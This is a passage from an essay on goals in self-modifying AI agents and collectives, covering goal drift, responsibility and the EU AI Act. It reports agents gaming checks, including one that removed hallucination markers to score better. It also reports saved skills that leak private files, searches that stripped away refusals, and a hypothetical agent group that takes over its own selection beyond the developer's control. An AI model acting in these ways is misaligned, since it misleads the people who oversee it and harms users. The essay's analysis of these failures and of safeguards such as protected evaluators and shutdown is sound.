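Another of their experiments comes closer to what people usually mean by a new goal. A customer-service agent kept a memory of past conversations and customers' ratings. Its behaviour on ten test requests was stable for the first 50 of 100 simulated conversations. Then it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had linked refunds with high ratings, and its safety score had fallen sharply. In a similar example, the agent offers refunds to customers who haven't asked for one.

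Shao and colleagues found this pattern in several professions and with several models, using 40 cases for which they wrote the memories themselves. With those memories, leading models chose the historically successful action over the interests of the customer or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without memories, none of the models did so. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, reduced the average rate of such choices from 71.8% to 51.4%.

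The habit was therefore in the saved text, not in the model. If the shop's owner knows that the memory is the cause, she can delete it, which is far easier than retraining a model.

### When an old goal outlasts its instruction

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two forms of goal drift, which summaries can cause in a long session. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from what the agent later reads, so the agent might forget about double charges and start redesigning the checkout page. In binding drift, the goal is still there, but the agent has lost track of which object it concerns, so it might try to stop double charges in the code for gift cards. Repeating the developer's sentence in every prompt should help with commitment drift but do little for binding drift.

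In an experiment reported in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), an agent spends 15 steps maximising profit, then is told to minimise emissions for another 10 steps, with its earlier messages still in its context. The simulation applies pressure against whichever goal is current. Some families of models switched much better than others, and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering did well. In a related test, a more explicit instruction helped some models resist drift. These agents couldn't edit themselves, so the results show only that an agent's history can interfere with following its current instruction. A self-modifying agent can also write that history into its code.

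*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that case by testing agents that save what they learn as "skills", written procedures for later use. Each agent worked through 18 tasks, half malicious and half harmless. The researchers then erased everything except the skills and gave the agents three more harmless tasks. In one example, a user asks for a script that sends local configuration files to a team server, and asks the agent to save it as standard practice. Much later, someone requests only the standard scripts for a fresh copy of the project, and the agent installs one that sends a private file to an outside address.

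All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 of them carried harm into the new session. A person wrote the harmful goal at the start, but nobody in the new session wanted it, and the agent carried it out as part of an innocent request.

### New goal, or badly written goal?

The systems may have acquired new goals, such as producing a clean log rather than a truthful one, or earning high ratings rather than treating customers well. Alternatively, they may have faithfully pursued goals that people had written badly.

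The second account is more convincing for the missing markers. Logs scored higher when the check found no imitated tool calls in them, and the search produced such a log. People had written both the score and an instruction to leave the markers alone, but only the score affected which agents were likely to have descendants, so the search as a whole was faithful to the score. A single edit can't show whether the model that wrote it was disobedient or merely careless.

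The lost refusals fit neither account very well. Nothing suggests that the ensemble step selected for harm, since it would presumably have chosen the more detailed answer to a harmless request too. People had asked for better programs and left out everything else they cared about, so their goal is better described as incomplete than as badly written. The loss of safety was a side effect of pursuing that goal.

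The refund habit is the hardest case. The agent used refunds to raise its ratings even when no customer had asked for money, and against the interests of the business it served. This looks like a goal of its own, but ratings were its only sign of success, and a new employee with the same feedback and no other guidance might well have learned the same habit.

There is a problem with blaming the writing every time, however. Whatever a system does, someone can look back at its score, find that the score permitted it, and declare that the system was only following orders. An account that fits every possible outcome can't be tested. To be worth anything, it has to predict what the system will do when somebody corrects the goal:

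| What the developer changes | If the goal was badly written | If the system has acquired another goal |
|---|---|---|
| She repairs the measure, scores every stored version again and resumes the search | The behaviour disappears once a better version is available | New versions keep bringing it back, though it lowers their score |
| She removes the score | Nothing favours the behaviour any longer, so it becomes no more common | The system goes on producing it |
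| She blocks the method it used | It does the task properly or finds another way to score | It finds another way to the same result, even when that earns nothing |

The first row is the most practical but easy to get wrong. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models make programs more efficient while still checking users' permissions. A typical change was to store a user's permission and look it up again only when the user's access token changed. This passed every test. The researchers then changed the rules so that someone higher up could withdraw a permission without changing the token, and the program kept acting for users who had lost permission.

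The researchers followed 48 such searches, using parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and another evolutionary system. When the old scores stayed in the archive, 22 searches kept selecting the same unsafe program, although each of their archives contained a correct one. After they rescored the stored programs, all 48 searches selected a correct one. On separately written tests, 3 of the 48 still behaved unsafely, so the repaired measure still missed some unsafe behavior.

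The 22 searches that kept their shortcut did so because the selection rule used out-of-date scores, but a developer who saw only those searches might have concluded that the programs were attached to the shortcut. Similarly, the system kept running the current program if it and all its proposed replacements failed the tests. Persistence is therefore weak evidence of a new goal until the developer has ruled out old scores, saved skills and rules that keep a failed version in service. The developer should also check where the tests came from, since *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports that a poisoned benchmark can make self-modifying agents write vulnerable code on unrelated tasks, and that the effect survives later rounds.

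Removing the reward is a fairer test for some systems than for others. If an agent has changed only its prompts and code, the developer can delete the new text and see what remains. Retraining, as in AgentEvolver, changes the model itself, and those changes remain after the rewards stop. An agent trained that way may keep doing what was once rewarded. That would show a lasting disposition, which could be a habit rather than a goal.

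The last row of the table requires more than persistence. A system with a goal should be able to reach it by a new route, and should sometimes accept a lower score to do so. If agent 114's descendants could no longer touch the markers and began to corrupt the log in some other way, they might still only be trying to earn points. If they kept corrupting it after a clean log had stopped earning points, the badly written score could no longer explain their behaviour. The published results on agent 114, the refund habit and the optimised workflow don't include such a test, so a badly written or incomplete goal remains the simpler explanation of all three.

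For the shop, the developer would first count double charges in the bank's records instead of the log. She would then rescore every stored workflow on that count, delete the saved notes and resume the search. If new workflows still merged two charges into one log entry, she would next check the designer agent's instructions and its underlying model, whose ordinary tendency to tidy logs could produce the same edit.

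## Testing whether the collective has goals of its own

Suppose that after all of those checks, new workflows still merge two charges into one log entry. The developer might say that the group wants a clean log. Before she can test that, she has to decide which group she means.

The collective could be the planner, coders and reviewer now working on a bug, or the archive of successive workflows together with the programs that rewrite and choose among them. It could also include people, such as the developer and the colleagues who send her bug reports. Philosophers have begun to discuss such mixed groups. A 2025 University of Oxford workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, opened with David Storrs-Fox's talk on whether a mixed human-AI group agent can be blameworthy.

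Whether the collective has goals of its own can depend on which parts count as the collective. The four agents start afresh on each bug, so they can hardly have an aim that takes weeks to pursue, such as getting better at repairs. The archive and its programs might have that aim, although none of the four agents has read the archive. The whole shop, including its people, aims to stay in business, but no program in the system represents that aim.

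### Three conditions for a group agent

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can itself be an agent, distinct from its members. They define an agent as something that has states representing how things are and states specifying how things should be, and that can process the two together so that it intervenes when they don't match. Dai (2024) applies this definition to language models in *Beyond Personhood*.

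On Dai's reading, a single language model easily meets these conditions. Its weights and its activity while processing the current text represent the world, its prompt and fine-tuning specify what it should bring about, and it intervenes by writing. The four agents in the shop also meet the conditions at least loosely as a group if they keep a shared file of the faults they have found, work from the developer's sentence, and can change the shop's code.

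In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) reserves group agency for collectives whose behaviour we can't explain without crediting the collective itself with beliefs and goals. Workers on strike or villagers who cooperate on a public good, he says, act jointly without forming a new agent. Economists, however, treat firms as profit-maximisers, and theorists of international relations treat states as players in a game. If our best theories need such goals to explain what a group does, List argues, we have a provisional reason to think the goals are real. The members may still disagree about what the group should aim for.

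He then extends the argument to AI. Agency can run on biological, electronic or social hardware, and he suggests that a group agent is a special case of artificial intelligence whose hardware is an organisation of people. A workflow of software agents would be an odd mixture, with the structure of an organisation but software as its members.

List disagrees here with Dennett, who holds that anything we can usefully and extensively predict by treating it as an agent is an agent. List takes successful prediction only as evidence that the three conditions hold. If the developer finds that "the group wants a clean log" predicts the next workflow well, she has some evidence of a group goal, but she still has to find the states that make up that goal.

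### Three reviewers and a vote

The clearest sign that an attitude belongs to a group is that it differs from what the members think. Voting can produce such a difference even when every member is reasonable.

Suppose the shop now has three reviewers, who all agree that a repair should go out if and only if it stops double charges and lets customers place two identical orders on purpose.

| | Stops double charges? | Allows deliberate repeat orders? | Release it? |
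|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each reviewer is consistent, the majority is not. It holds that the repair meets both conditions and that any repair meeting both should be released, but also that this repair should not be released.

A group that has to act needs a rule that avoids this inconsistency. If the reviewers vote only on the two premises and a program draws the conclusion, the group releases the repair even though two of the three reviewers oppose it. If they vote only on the conclusion, the group sends the repair back to the coders but can't tell them what to fix, because for each possible fault, a majority says the repair doesn't have it.

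Suppose there is also a third condition, such as that refunds still work. If each of the three reviewers rejects a different condition, every condition passes by two votes to one, and the group releases a repair that each reviewer would have stopped.

List cites formal results showing that this applies to more than one rule. In general, a group can't be rational if its view on every question has to follow from its members' views on that same question, whether by majority or a similar rule. The members' views on all the questions, taken together, can still determine the group's views. *Group agency and social ontology* describes group agency as having "individualistic" foundations, so List is not proposing a group mind that exists independently of its members.

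Although a judgment about one repair is not yet a goal, the second condition is partly a view about what the shop should allow. Voting on such views can produce inconsistent results as easily as voting on views about code.

### When a program chose the voting rule

A designer agent could have written the rule about voting on premises. Who wrote the rule affects whose preferences the group acts on, but not whether the group is an agent, because List and Pettit's conditions don't depend on the rule's author.

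Assume that each reviewer judges each of the two original conditions correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three is then right about a given condition with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. The chances that the group releases a repair are:

| The repair | Vote on the premises | Vote on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Meets both conditions | 80% | 70% |
| Stops double charges but blocks repeat orders | 9% | 7% |

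Voting on the premises lets through more good repairs and also more bad ones. A search scored on how many old bugs the group repairs will tend to keep that rule. A shop owner who would rather live with a bug for another day than turn away a paying customer might choose the other one. The program has then settled how cautious the group is, and nobody may have noticed that there was a choice. (Real reviewers that run on the same model would share many of their mistakes, so the gap could be smaller or larger than this.)

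The rule can also affect how far the group behaves like a single agent. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in all, who voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with its own preferences. They compared these predictions with a baseline prediction that pollution would stay the same.

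When each country adopted its median citizen's choice, treating countries as agents cut the error by 89%. Under a more elaborate rule, which used payments to give citizens an incentive to report their preferences honestly, it cut the error by 95%. When a randomly drawn citizen decided for everyone, the predictions were 9% worse than predicting no change. The simulation is deliberately simple, and a randomly drawn decision-maker is hard to predict under any model. Still, a designer agent that swaps one voting rule for another could make a group more or less like a single agent, even if the designer's instructions don't mention agency.

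### If its actions had different effects

List's conditions require identifying beliefs and goals, which is awkward in a system made of prompts and code. Kenton and colleagues avoid this problem by asking what a system would do if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't trying to block it, because the rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

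They illustrate their method with a mouse on a strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, and going left only 30%. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse can learn this, it goes left. It also changes direction if the ice gets so bad that it usually slides the wrong way.

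A further step separates goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. The developer could do something similar by making her tests pass or fail for reasons unrelated to payments. If the search still moves towards whatever passes, it pursues passing for its own sake, in this technical sense.

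The result of the test depends on what we count as the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone fails. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so it passes if we count the process that created it as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most agents trained by reinforcement learning, where the finished agent generally fails but the training process passes. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

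The method has two limits that matter for the shop. The first is that its result depends on which variables the modeller includes. If she leaves out what a system values, she will mistake one of its causes for the goal. A developer who left the bank's records out of her model might conclude that the group aims at the payment log, when the log was only a means.

The test also treats agents that share a goal as a single agent. In one example, a robot helps a person whose preferences it can't observe directly, and the test assigns every decision to one agent. Kenton and colleagues treat this as an error to fix. The developer therefore can't use the test to determine whether she and her system form one collective or are two agents with the same goal.

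### Several agents that act as one

Jørgensen and colleagues ask when several agents together count as one agent. They first define a single agent relative to a utility function *U*, which scores outcomes, and a notion of rationality. This notion is usually best response, which means that in any circumstances *c*, the agent's policy is among those that maximise the expected value of *U*.

*s* ∈ arg max E[*U* | *s*, *c*]

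By this definition even a rock is an agent, because any behaviour maximises a *U* that gives every outcome the same score. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two sets of circumstances.

A group is a collective agent if a simpler model, with one agent in place of the members, correctly predicts what the group does, including what it would do after a change. Let τ translate the detailed outcomes *V* into the simpler model's terms, and let ω translate changes in the same way. For every change *y* that ω covers, the two models must agree:

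P(τ(*V*) after *y*) = P\*(*V*\* after ω(*y*))

The starred terms belong to the simpler model. Changing the real group and then summarising the result gives the same outcome as summarising the change first and applying it to the imaginary single agent.

Their main example is a common design in reinforcement learning. A critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its only aim is to predict accurately. An actor picks whichever action the critic rates highest. If action A earns a reward 26% of the time and action B 58%, the critic predicts these figures and the actor picks B. If A becomes more likely to earn a reward than B, the critic's predictions change and the actor picks A. Neither aims at reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, the pair acts exactly like one agent that does.

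The shop could easily have such a pair. One agent might predict how many tests each proposed repair will pass, while another installs the one predicted to pass the most. Together they pursue the goal of passing tests, although no one assigned that goal to either agent.

Sharing a goal doesn't guarantee collective agency. Suppose the two coders can each use an old or a new format for order numbers. The repair is worth 2 if both use the new format, 1 if both use the old one, and 0 if they differ. A single agent would always choose the new format for both. But if each coder only chooses the best response to what the other is doing, they can get stuck on the old format, because switching alone would reduce the repair's value from 1 to 0. Jørgensen and colleagues find that two such agents don't together count as a single agent, but would if each chose on the correct assumption that the other would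 follow.

### A fixed workflow and a redesigned one

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if none of its members' policies responds to any change in circumstances. The proof assumes that the simpler model doesn't merge different things the group could observe.

Unlike a thermostat, an agent built on a language model can respond to some changes without retraining or a new prompt. For example, it will often act differently after reading an error message about a changed payment system. Whether a group passes the causal test can therefore depend on which effect the tester changes.

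For example, suppose the shop changes its release process so that a repair goes live as soon as a coder saves it. The reviewer's objections used to stop bad repairs, but now they arrive after customers have run into the problem.

| Collective | Response to the new process | What the response serves |
|---|---|---|
| Four agents in a workflow that the developer fixed | A coder may delay saving, but the review still comes last | The agents' assignments |
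| The workflow and the programs that redesign it | The review moves ahead of the save, if that raises the score | The evaluator's score |
| The developer and the whole system | She can also add a test for repairs that go live too early | Whatever she wants the score to measure |

The system that redesigns its workflow can adapt its division of labour, which the fixed group can't do, but only if the change in conditions affects its practice runs. If those runs take place on a copy of the shop where nothing goes live, a late review does no harm, and the system will keep the old order of steps. Once the developer ends the search and installs the winning workflow, that workflow is much like the thermostat, because the process that gave it most of its direction has stopped.

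So there is a stronger case for calling the redesigning system an agent than for calling the four members of a fixed workflow one. The redesigning system adapts towards a score that the developer chose. Causal tests identify what a system pursues, and their result is the same whether that aim came from a person, a program or an accident.

### Reeds in a pond

Biologists face a similar puzzle about groups of cells. Natural selection can act on groups only if the groups vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. Early clumps of cells could not reproduce as clumps, so it is hard to see how selection among clumps could have given them that ability.

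Andrew Black, Pierrick Bourrat and Paul Rainey proposed an answer in *Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality* (2020). In their mathematical model, food comes in separate patches. Cells multiply within a patch, and from time to time a few disperse and colonise new patches. In a pond, for example, microbes might form a mat around each reed. The reeds keep the mats apart, and when one mat dies, cells from another take over its reed.

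Within a mat, fast-growing cells crowd out slow ones. But if dispersal is rare, a mat full of fast growers runs out of food and has few cells left to disperse, so mats of slower growers leave more descendants. Selection therefore favours slower growth, as if the mats were organisms, although the cells have done nothing to make the mats into units. When each new mat starts from a single cell, selection in the model can even favour a division of labour in reproduction. The scaffold is the set of outside conditions that causes selection between mats, which would stop if someone pulled up the reeds.

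The search programs described earlier provide a scaffold for agents. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an outer program keeps the versions separate, copies one parent to make each child and sets how often each version reproduces. If a group's workflow evolves this way, a reviewer that slows down the coders can survive because the whole workflow scores better with it, even if no agent acts to keep the group together.

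However, the comparison leaves out that a person wrote the evaluator to encourage something in particular and can rewrite it, whereas nobody planted the reeds to encourage slow growth.

### Taking over selection

A mat would no longer need the reeds if its cells evolved a way to do what the reeds do, such as releasing single founder cells at intervals. The group would then have taken over a condition that used to come from outside. The exact point at which this happens is hard to identify because a mat might manage its own dispersal and still depend on the reeds to keep it apart from its neighbours. A natural test is to remove one outside condition at a time and see whether the group still reproduces as a group.

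To sustain itself, a self-modifying system would have to take over copying its versions, running them, comparing them and deciding which ones continue. Published systems do little of this themselves. In one trial of *Hyperagents*, the agents rewrote the rule for choosing parents (the versions from which new ones are made), but the evaluator stayed fixed. If the researchers had switched off the outer program, the system would have produced no further generations.

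The developer might instead shut down her search and find, a week later, that the bug-fixing group has scheduled its own nightly trials. It copies itself, tests the copies and starts each morning from the best one. The group would have taken over the selection process, which should worry her on security grounds alone, but it might not have taken over the standard for choosing the best copy. If the trials still use her file of tests, she can redirect the group by editing the file. If the group has written its own tests and keeps using them whatever she puts in hers, she no longer passes the control test.

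Even if the nightly trials showed that the group keeps its own selection going, that wouldn't prove that it has goals in List and Pettit's sense. To be a group agent, it would also have to represent its situation and act on what it represents. An oak reproduces without anybody's help, but few people think it has beliefs about the forest. A group of agents that reads logs and plans repairs could probably meet the requirement more easily than an oak.

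### Instrument or agent?

Many people would say that attributing goals to the collective takes a figure of speech too seriously. Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* that people set an AI system's purposes from outside, however large and complicated the system is. When it stops serving those purposes, its makers and operators modify it, as they would any tool. Calling it an agent draws attention away from the companies and authorities that built it or use it for their own ends.

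Philosophers had long made similar arguments about human groups. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes two. Shortly after the Second World War, H. D. Lewis held that only individuals act, and that talk of collective agency is at most shorthand for what they do. Manuel Velasquez later argued that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. In his view, only people have real intentions, and we treat groups "as if" they had them, either by analogy or because the law requires it.

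This view is stronger for software than for companies. Economists may have to attribute an aim to a firm because they can't inspect what all its employees believe, whereas the developer can read every prompt, message, test and line of code in her system. If she traces the merged log entries to one badly written test and one sentence in a coder's prompt, saying that "the group wants a clean log" adds nothing to the explanation. It may even have delayed her by leading her to look for a motive instead of a faulty line.

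Rehak also claims that AI systems have no internal representation of their situation, and that agency requires a moment of conscious decision. The instrument view is stronger without either claim. It is hard to argue that an agent represents nothing when it can map an unfamiliar program and find the fault in it. And if agency required conscious decision, companies wouldn't be agents either. On a related view, which Dai calls volitional, agents decide in accordance with their own desires, and AI doesn't count as an ethical agent. This view is harder to dismiss, but it shifts the argument to what makes a desire one's own.

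List replies that an AI system above a certain threshold of autonomy is a new agent, however it came into existence. He compares it to a child whose parents do a great deal to make her who she is, but who still grows up to be a distinct agent with goals of her own. Dennett's example of the survival machine supports the same conclusion. If a goal that came from outside couldn't be an agent's own, someone brought up to value honesty wouldn't really value it.

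A defender of the instrument view can answer that parents can't remove their adult daughter's honesty, while a developer can replace her agents' goals and they will pursue the new ones. This is a real difference, but it shows only that the developer controls the goal. If a manager moves an employee from fraud cases to refunds, the employee really does start trying to process refunds. The goal is the manager's because he set it and can change it, but it is also the employee's because it guides what she does. Much of the dispute comes from using "its own goal" to mean sometimes a goal that the group has and sometimes a goal that nobody else set.

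The vote on three conditions is a problem for the claim about shorthand. "The group decided to release the repair" can't be short for "the reviewers thought it should go out", because all of them thought it shouldn't. It could be short for a longer statement that lists every vote and the rule for combining them. With three reviewers, the longer statement is easy to give and explains more. Nobody could have given such a statement for the thousands of agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, but saying that the agents were looking for a flow that breaks down predicts a good deal of what they did. By List's standard, this is a provisional reason to think that the group really had that goal, and it had the goal because OpenAI's staff assigned it.

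The instrument view therefore seems right about who sets the goals of the systems described so far, but this doesn't show that the groups have no goals of their own. The two sides would make different predictions only about a group that kept pursuing its old standard after its developer had adopted a new one, with no stale scores or saved notes to explain it. The searches that kept selecting programs with unsafe permission checks switched to programs that passed the corrected tests once the researchers had rescored the archives, so they were not such a case.

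## Deciding who answers for the goal and keeping people in charge of it

Suppose the developer's search runs for thirty rounds overnight, and in the morning she installs the best-scoring workflow without reading it. One of its instructions to a coder is to lock the account of anyone who sends two payment requests within a minute. The next day a man places two orders for the same lamp within a minute, and the shop locks him out. He can no longer see or cancel his orders, and he wants to know who is responsible.

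Blaming the agents would not help him, even if the group has a goal in List's sense. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann argue that blame and punishment make sense only if they can affect their target, which excludes today's software. He therefore has to find a person to blame, but some philosophers think there may be no one who deserves it.

### Losing the control that blame requires

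*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. To control something, they have to know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine specifies what it will do in the operating manual, which passes control to the operator. An operator who uses the machine as specified answers for the results, but the maker answers if the machine does something else.

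No manual can specify what a learning machine will do after a month of use. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower learn when and where people need them. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but it couldn't have predicted this wait. The wait isn't a construction fault either, because mistakes are an unavoidable part of learning by trial and error.

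Matthias orders programming methods by how much control they leave the programmer. A programmer who writes code line by line can find and correct any mistake in it. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from written rules, the programmer may not know the order in which the system applies the rules, but can still read and change them. Programmers can only test a neural network from outside. With genetic programming, in which simulated evolution writes the software, the programmer "creates a machine that programs itself". Nobody then has enough control to deserve blame for what the machine does. Matthias thinks society can't realistically give up such machines, so it has to find another way to deal with the harm.

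The account lock doesn't fit neatly into this order. A search produced it, as in genetic programming, but it is one English sentence in a file, and the developer could have deleted it in seconds. She would have known about it if she had looked. The argument is stronger for the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, because one person would have needed years to read their messages.

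### Answering for the risk

Lauwaert and Oimann argue that people can be responsible for harm even if they had no control at the moment it happened. For example, a driver who knows she has epilepsy might have a seizure at the wheel and injure a cyclist. She couldn't steer, but she knew the risk, could weigh it against her wish to drive, and got into the car. On their view, someone is responsible for a result if they helped to cause it, could deliberate and decide for themselves, and knew or should have known that this kind of result might happen, even if they didn't foresee the particular one.

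By this standard, the developer answers for the locked account. She chose to install the workflow, and anyone who automates repairs to a payment system should expect that some repair will block an honest customer.

Lauwaert and Oimann place responsibility mainly on users, such as the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon. By contrast, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) cites Goetze's view that designers must be accountable however autonomous their systems are. The paper adds that calling a system an agent does not move moral responsibility from people to the system, just as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee does harm.

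The developer is both a user and a designer, since she uses a vendor's tool to build a workflow for the shop. If the vendor knew that its tool tends to write rules like the account lock and didn't warn her, much of the blame should move to the vendor. If her manager gave her only ten minutes to install the workflow, some should move to him. Even when several people share the blame, someone is still responsible. Lauwaert and Oimann compare such cases to the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987 after one person left its doors open and another failed to check them. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out each one's share.

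The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Matthias allows, in a footnote, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for the executive's wait. If two developers each install a workflow without reading it, and only one of the workflows locks anybody out, both developers are equally careless because they took the same risk. Matthias's argument implies that the unlucky developer is responsible for her carelessness but not for the lost lamps. Lauwaert and Oimann reply that people who take a risk accept that they may be punished if it goes wrong.

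That reply is convincing when the risk was easy to avoid, and reading one workflow usually takes little effort. It is weaker for another of Matthias's examples, a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist, because refusing the risk there means patients get no diagnosis.

Lauwaert and Oimann accept that a gap in responsibility may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm. That gap shrinks as researchers publish failures. A few years ago, a developer could hardly have known that a search for better programming workflows might remove most of an agent's refusals. Shao and colleagues have since reported this effect, so a developer who runs such a search today should check for it.

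Matthias also mentions another sense of responsibility, being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs when asked. The unread workflow leaves a gap in this kind of responsibility. The developer may deserve the blame for the account lock, but when the customer asks why the shop has such a rule, she can't give him a reason because she never had one.

### Purpose and change in the EU AI Act

A law can specify in advance who must answer, without settling who deserves blame. The European Union's 2024 AI Act does this partly through documents that work like Matthias's operating manual. Its strictest general requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that rank job applicants. Repairing an online shop's code doesn't count as high-risk, so suppose instead that a company sells a recruiting workflow that rewrites itself every night.

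A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is, roughly, whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under their own name. The recruiting company therefore fixes the purpose in writing. That purpose remains the company's whatever the workflow does later, just as the charity's charter still stated the founder's aim after the managers had replaced every procedure.

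A "substantial modification" is a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect whether the system meets those requirements or alter its intended purpose. After such a change, the provider has to assess the system again. A customer who makes such a change to a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties.

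There is an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Changes that the provider determined in advance, assessed at the start and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial. The Act's introductory text describes these as automatic changes in *how* a system carries out its functions, which is close to the distinction between procedure and goal. For the recruiting workflow, the rules would probably work like this:

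| What the program changes | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| It reads references before CVs, within limits that the provider assessed and documented | Not a substantial modification |
| It starts rejecting borderline applicants by default, which nobody planned, and its accuracy falls below what the Act requires | Substantial, because it affects compliance |
| It starts ranking current employees for dismissal | Substantial, because the purpose has changed |

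It is hard to say what counts as determining a change in advance. The company can specify which files the program may edit and which tests a new version must pass, but it can't list the sentences the program will write. If the exception covers only changes the company could describe individually, a program that rewrites itself nightly could need hundreds of new assessments a year. If it covers any change that passes the tests, applicants are protected only from the problems those tests catch. A design like Self-Harness, which allows edits only at marked points in one file, would be much easier to document than a hyperagent that can rewrite nearly everything.

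The rules on who takes over the provider's duties are also written as if a person or company made the change. If the program rewrites itself beyond its documented limits while a customer is using it, the company that built in this ability and the customer who left it running could each say the other is responsible. A contract can specify in advance which of them will monitor changes, but it can't cancel legal duties.

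The high-risk requirements were due to apply to uses such as recruiting from August 2026. Amendments in 2026 moved that date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. Most systems already in use by the relevant date must meet the requirements only if their design later changes significantly. A workflow that redesigns itself could therefore make its provider subject to the requirements without anyone deciding to change the workflow.

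### Writing the objective and drawing the boundary

The developer can't remove every risk, but she can decide what she will still control. Her first choice is who writes the objective. It should be someone who will have to answer for the result and who knows what the shop's customers need, and a single phrase is rarely enough. She could write:

"Each customer pays once per order. Customers can still place two identical orders on purpose. Do not restrict anyone's account. Ask me before changing anything else that a customer would notice."

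This protects the origin of the goal and gives her something to check the workflow against. The account lock would now contradict a written instruction. A confirmation form can help her find such cases, but she will still miss some. The objective also fails if the agents never receive all of it, or if the evaluator rewards something else.

Second, she decides what the system cannot edit. This should include the evaluator, the test data, the rule for choosing which version to build on, the permissions and the logs, because whoever can rewrite them can redirect the search. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026), a design proposal for assistants that improve themselves, adds spending limits and the shutdown mechanism to this list. In that design, the protected parts would run under a separate administrator's account and, for high-risk systems, on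 a separate machine. The system would refuse a change if a policy were missing or the evaluator were uncertain.

Yang also limits the permissions of a new agent that combines parts of two others. The new agent can start only with permissions that both parents had and the owner approves. If one parent may edit payment code and read orders, and the other may edit payment code and send emails, their child may only edit payment code. Without this rule, a search that combines agents could produce one that reads every order and emails the contents to strangers, even though nobody gave any agent both permissions.

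A boundary keeps people in control only if software enforces it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination trial, the agent removed the markers despite instructions to leave them alone. This was objective hacking, and the agent did it without touching the checking code, so protecting the evaluator is not enough if agents can alter the evidence it uses. A fixed boundary also keeps the developer's mistakes in place. If a mistake in her test script makes it crash, the agents can only report the crash and wait.

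### Approval without understanding

Her third choice is which changes need a person's approval. Approving every edit would take her back to copying messages by hand. She could let a program accept changes to the order of steps, and review any change that adds a permission, alters what counts as success or affects what customers see herself. For changes accepted automatically, Yang proposes that a new version must beat the old one by a set margin on tasks it hasn't seen, pass a safety threshold and add no more than a set amount of risk. The new version would also have to stay within approved permissions, with a complete record of where the change came from and a way to undo it.

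Approval protects against changes that the tests don't measure, but only if the person understands what she approves. The volume of changes makes this difficult. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026), AI agents drafted 110 million proposed code changes on GitHub in September 2026, about six times as many as in March. At five minutes each, reading them would take more than nine million hours, or a month's full-time work for about 57,000 people.

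Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that people remain involved in AI research and development at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, even though parts of the work are becoming automated. It finds no significant acceleration of that work as a whole. Decrypt, a technology news site, reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that about 88% of the lab's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. People can do this even when AI writes most of the code. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generates three quarters of Google's new code and developers then review it.

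The 88% figure shows that one leading laboratory had not handed most of its changes over to AI, but it is weak evidence that people understood those changes. A change counts as steered whether someone typed one sentence and accepted the result or spent a day correcting it. The figure also covers code changes in general, most of which don't alter a system's goal. It may soon be out of date. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published in late November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

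The developer can check her own understanding before she approves a workflow. She writes down what she expects it to do in a particular case, such as a customer ordering two lamps, then runs that case to see if she was right. A colleague could also test her review by occasionally slipping a harmful instruction into a proposed version. If she approves seven out of ten of these altered versions, her approval does little to keep harmful instructions out and mostly determines whom people will blame.

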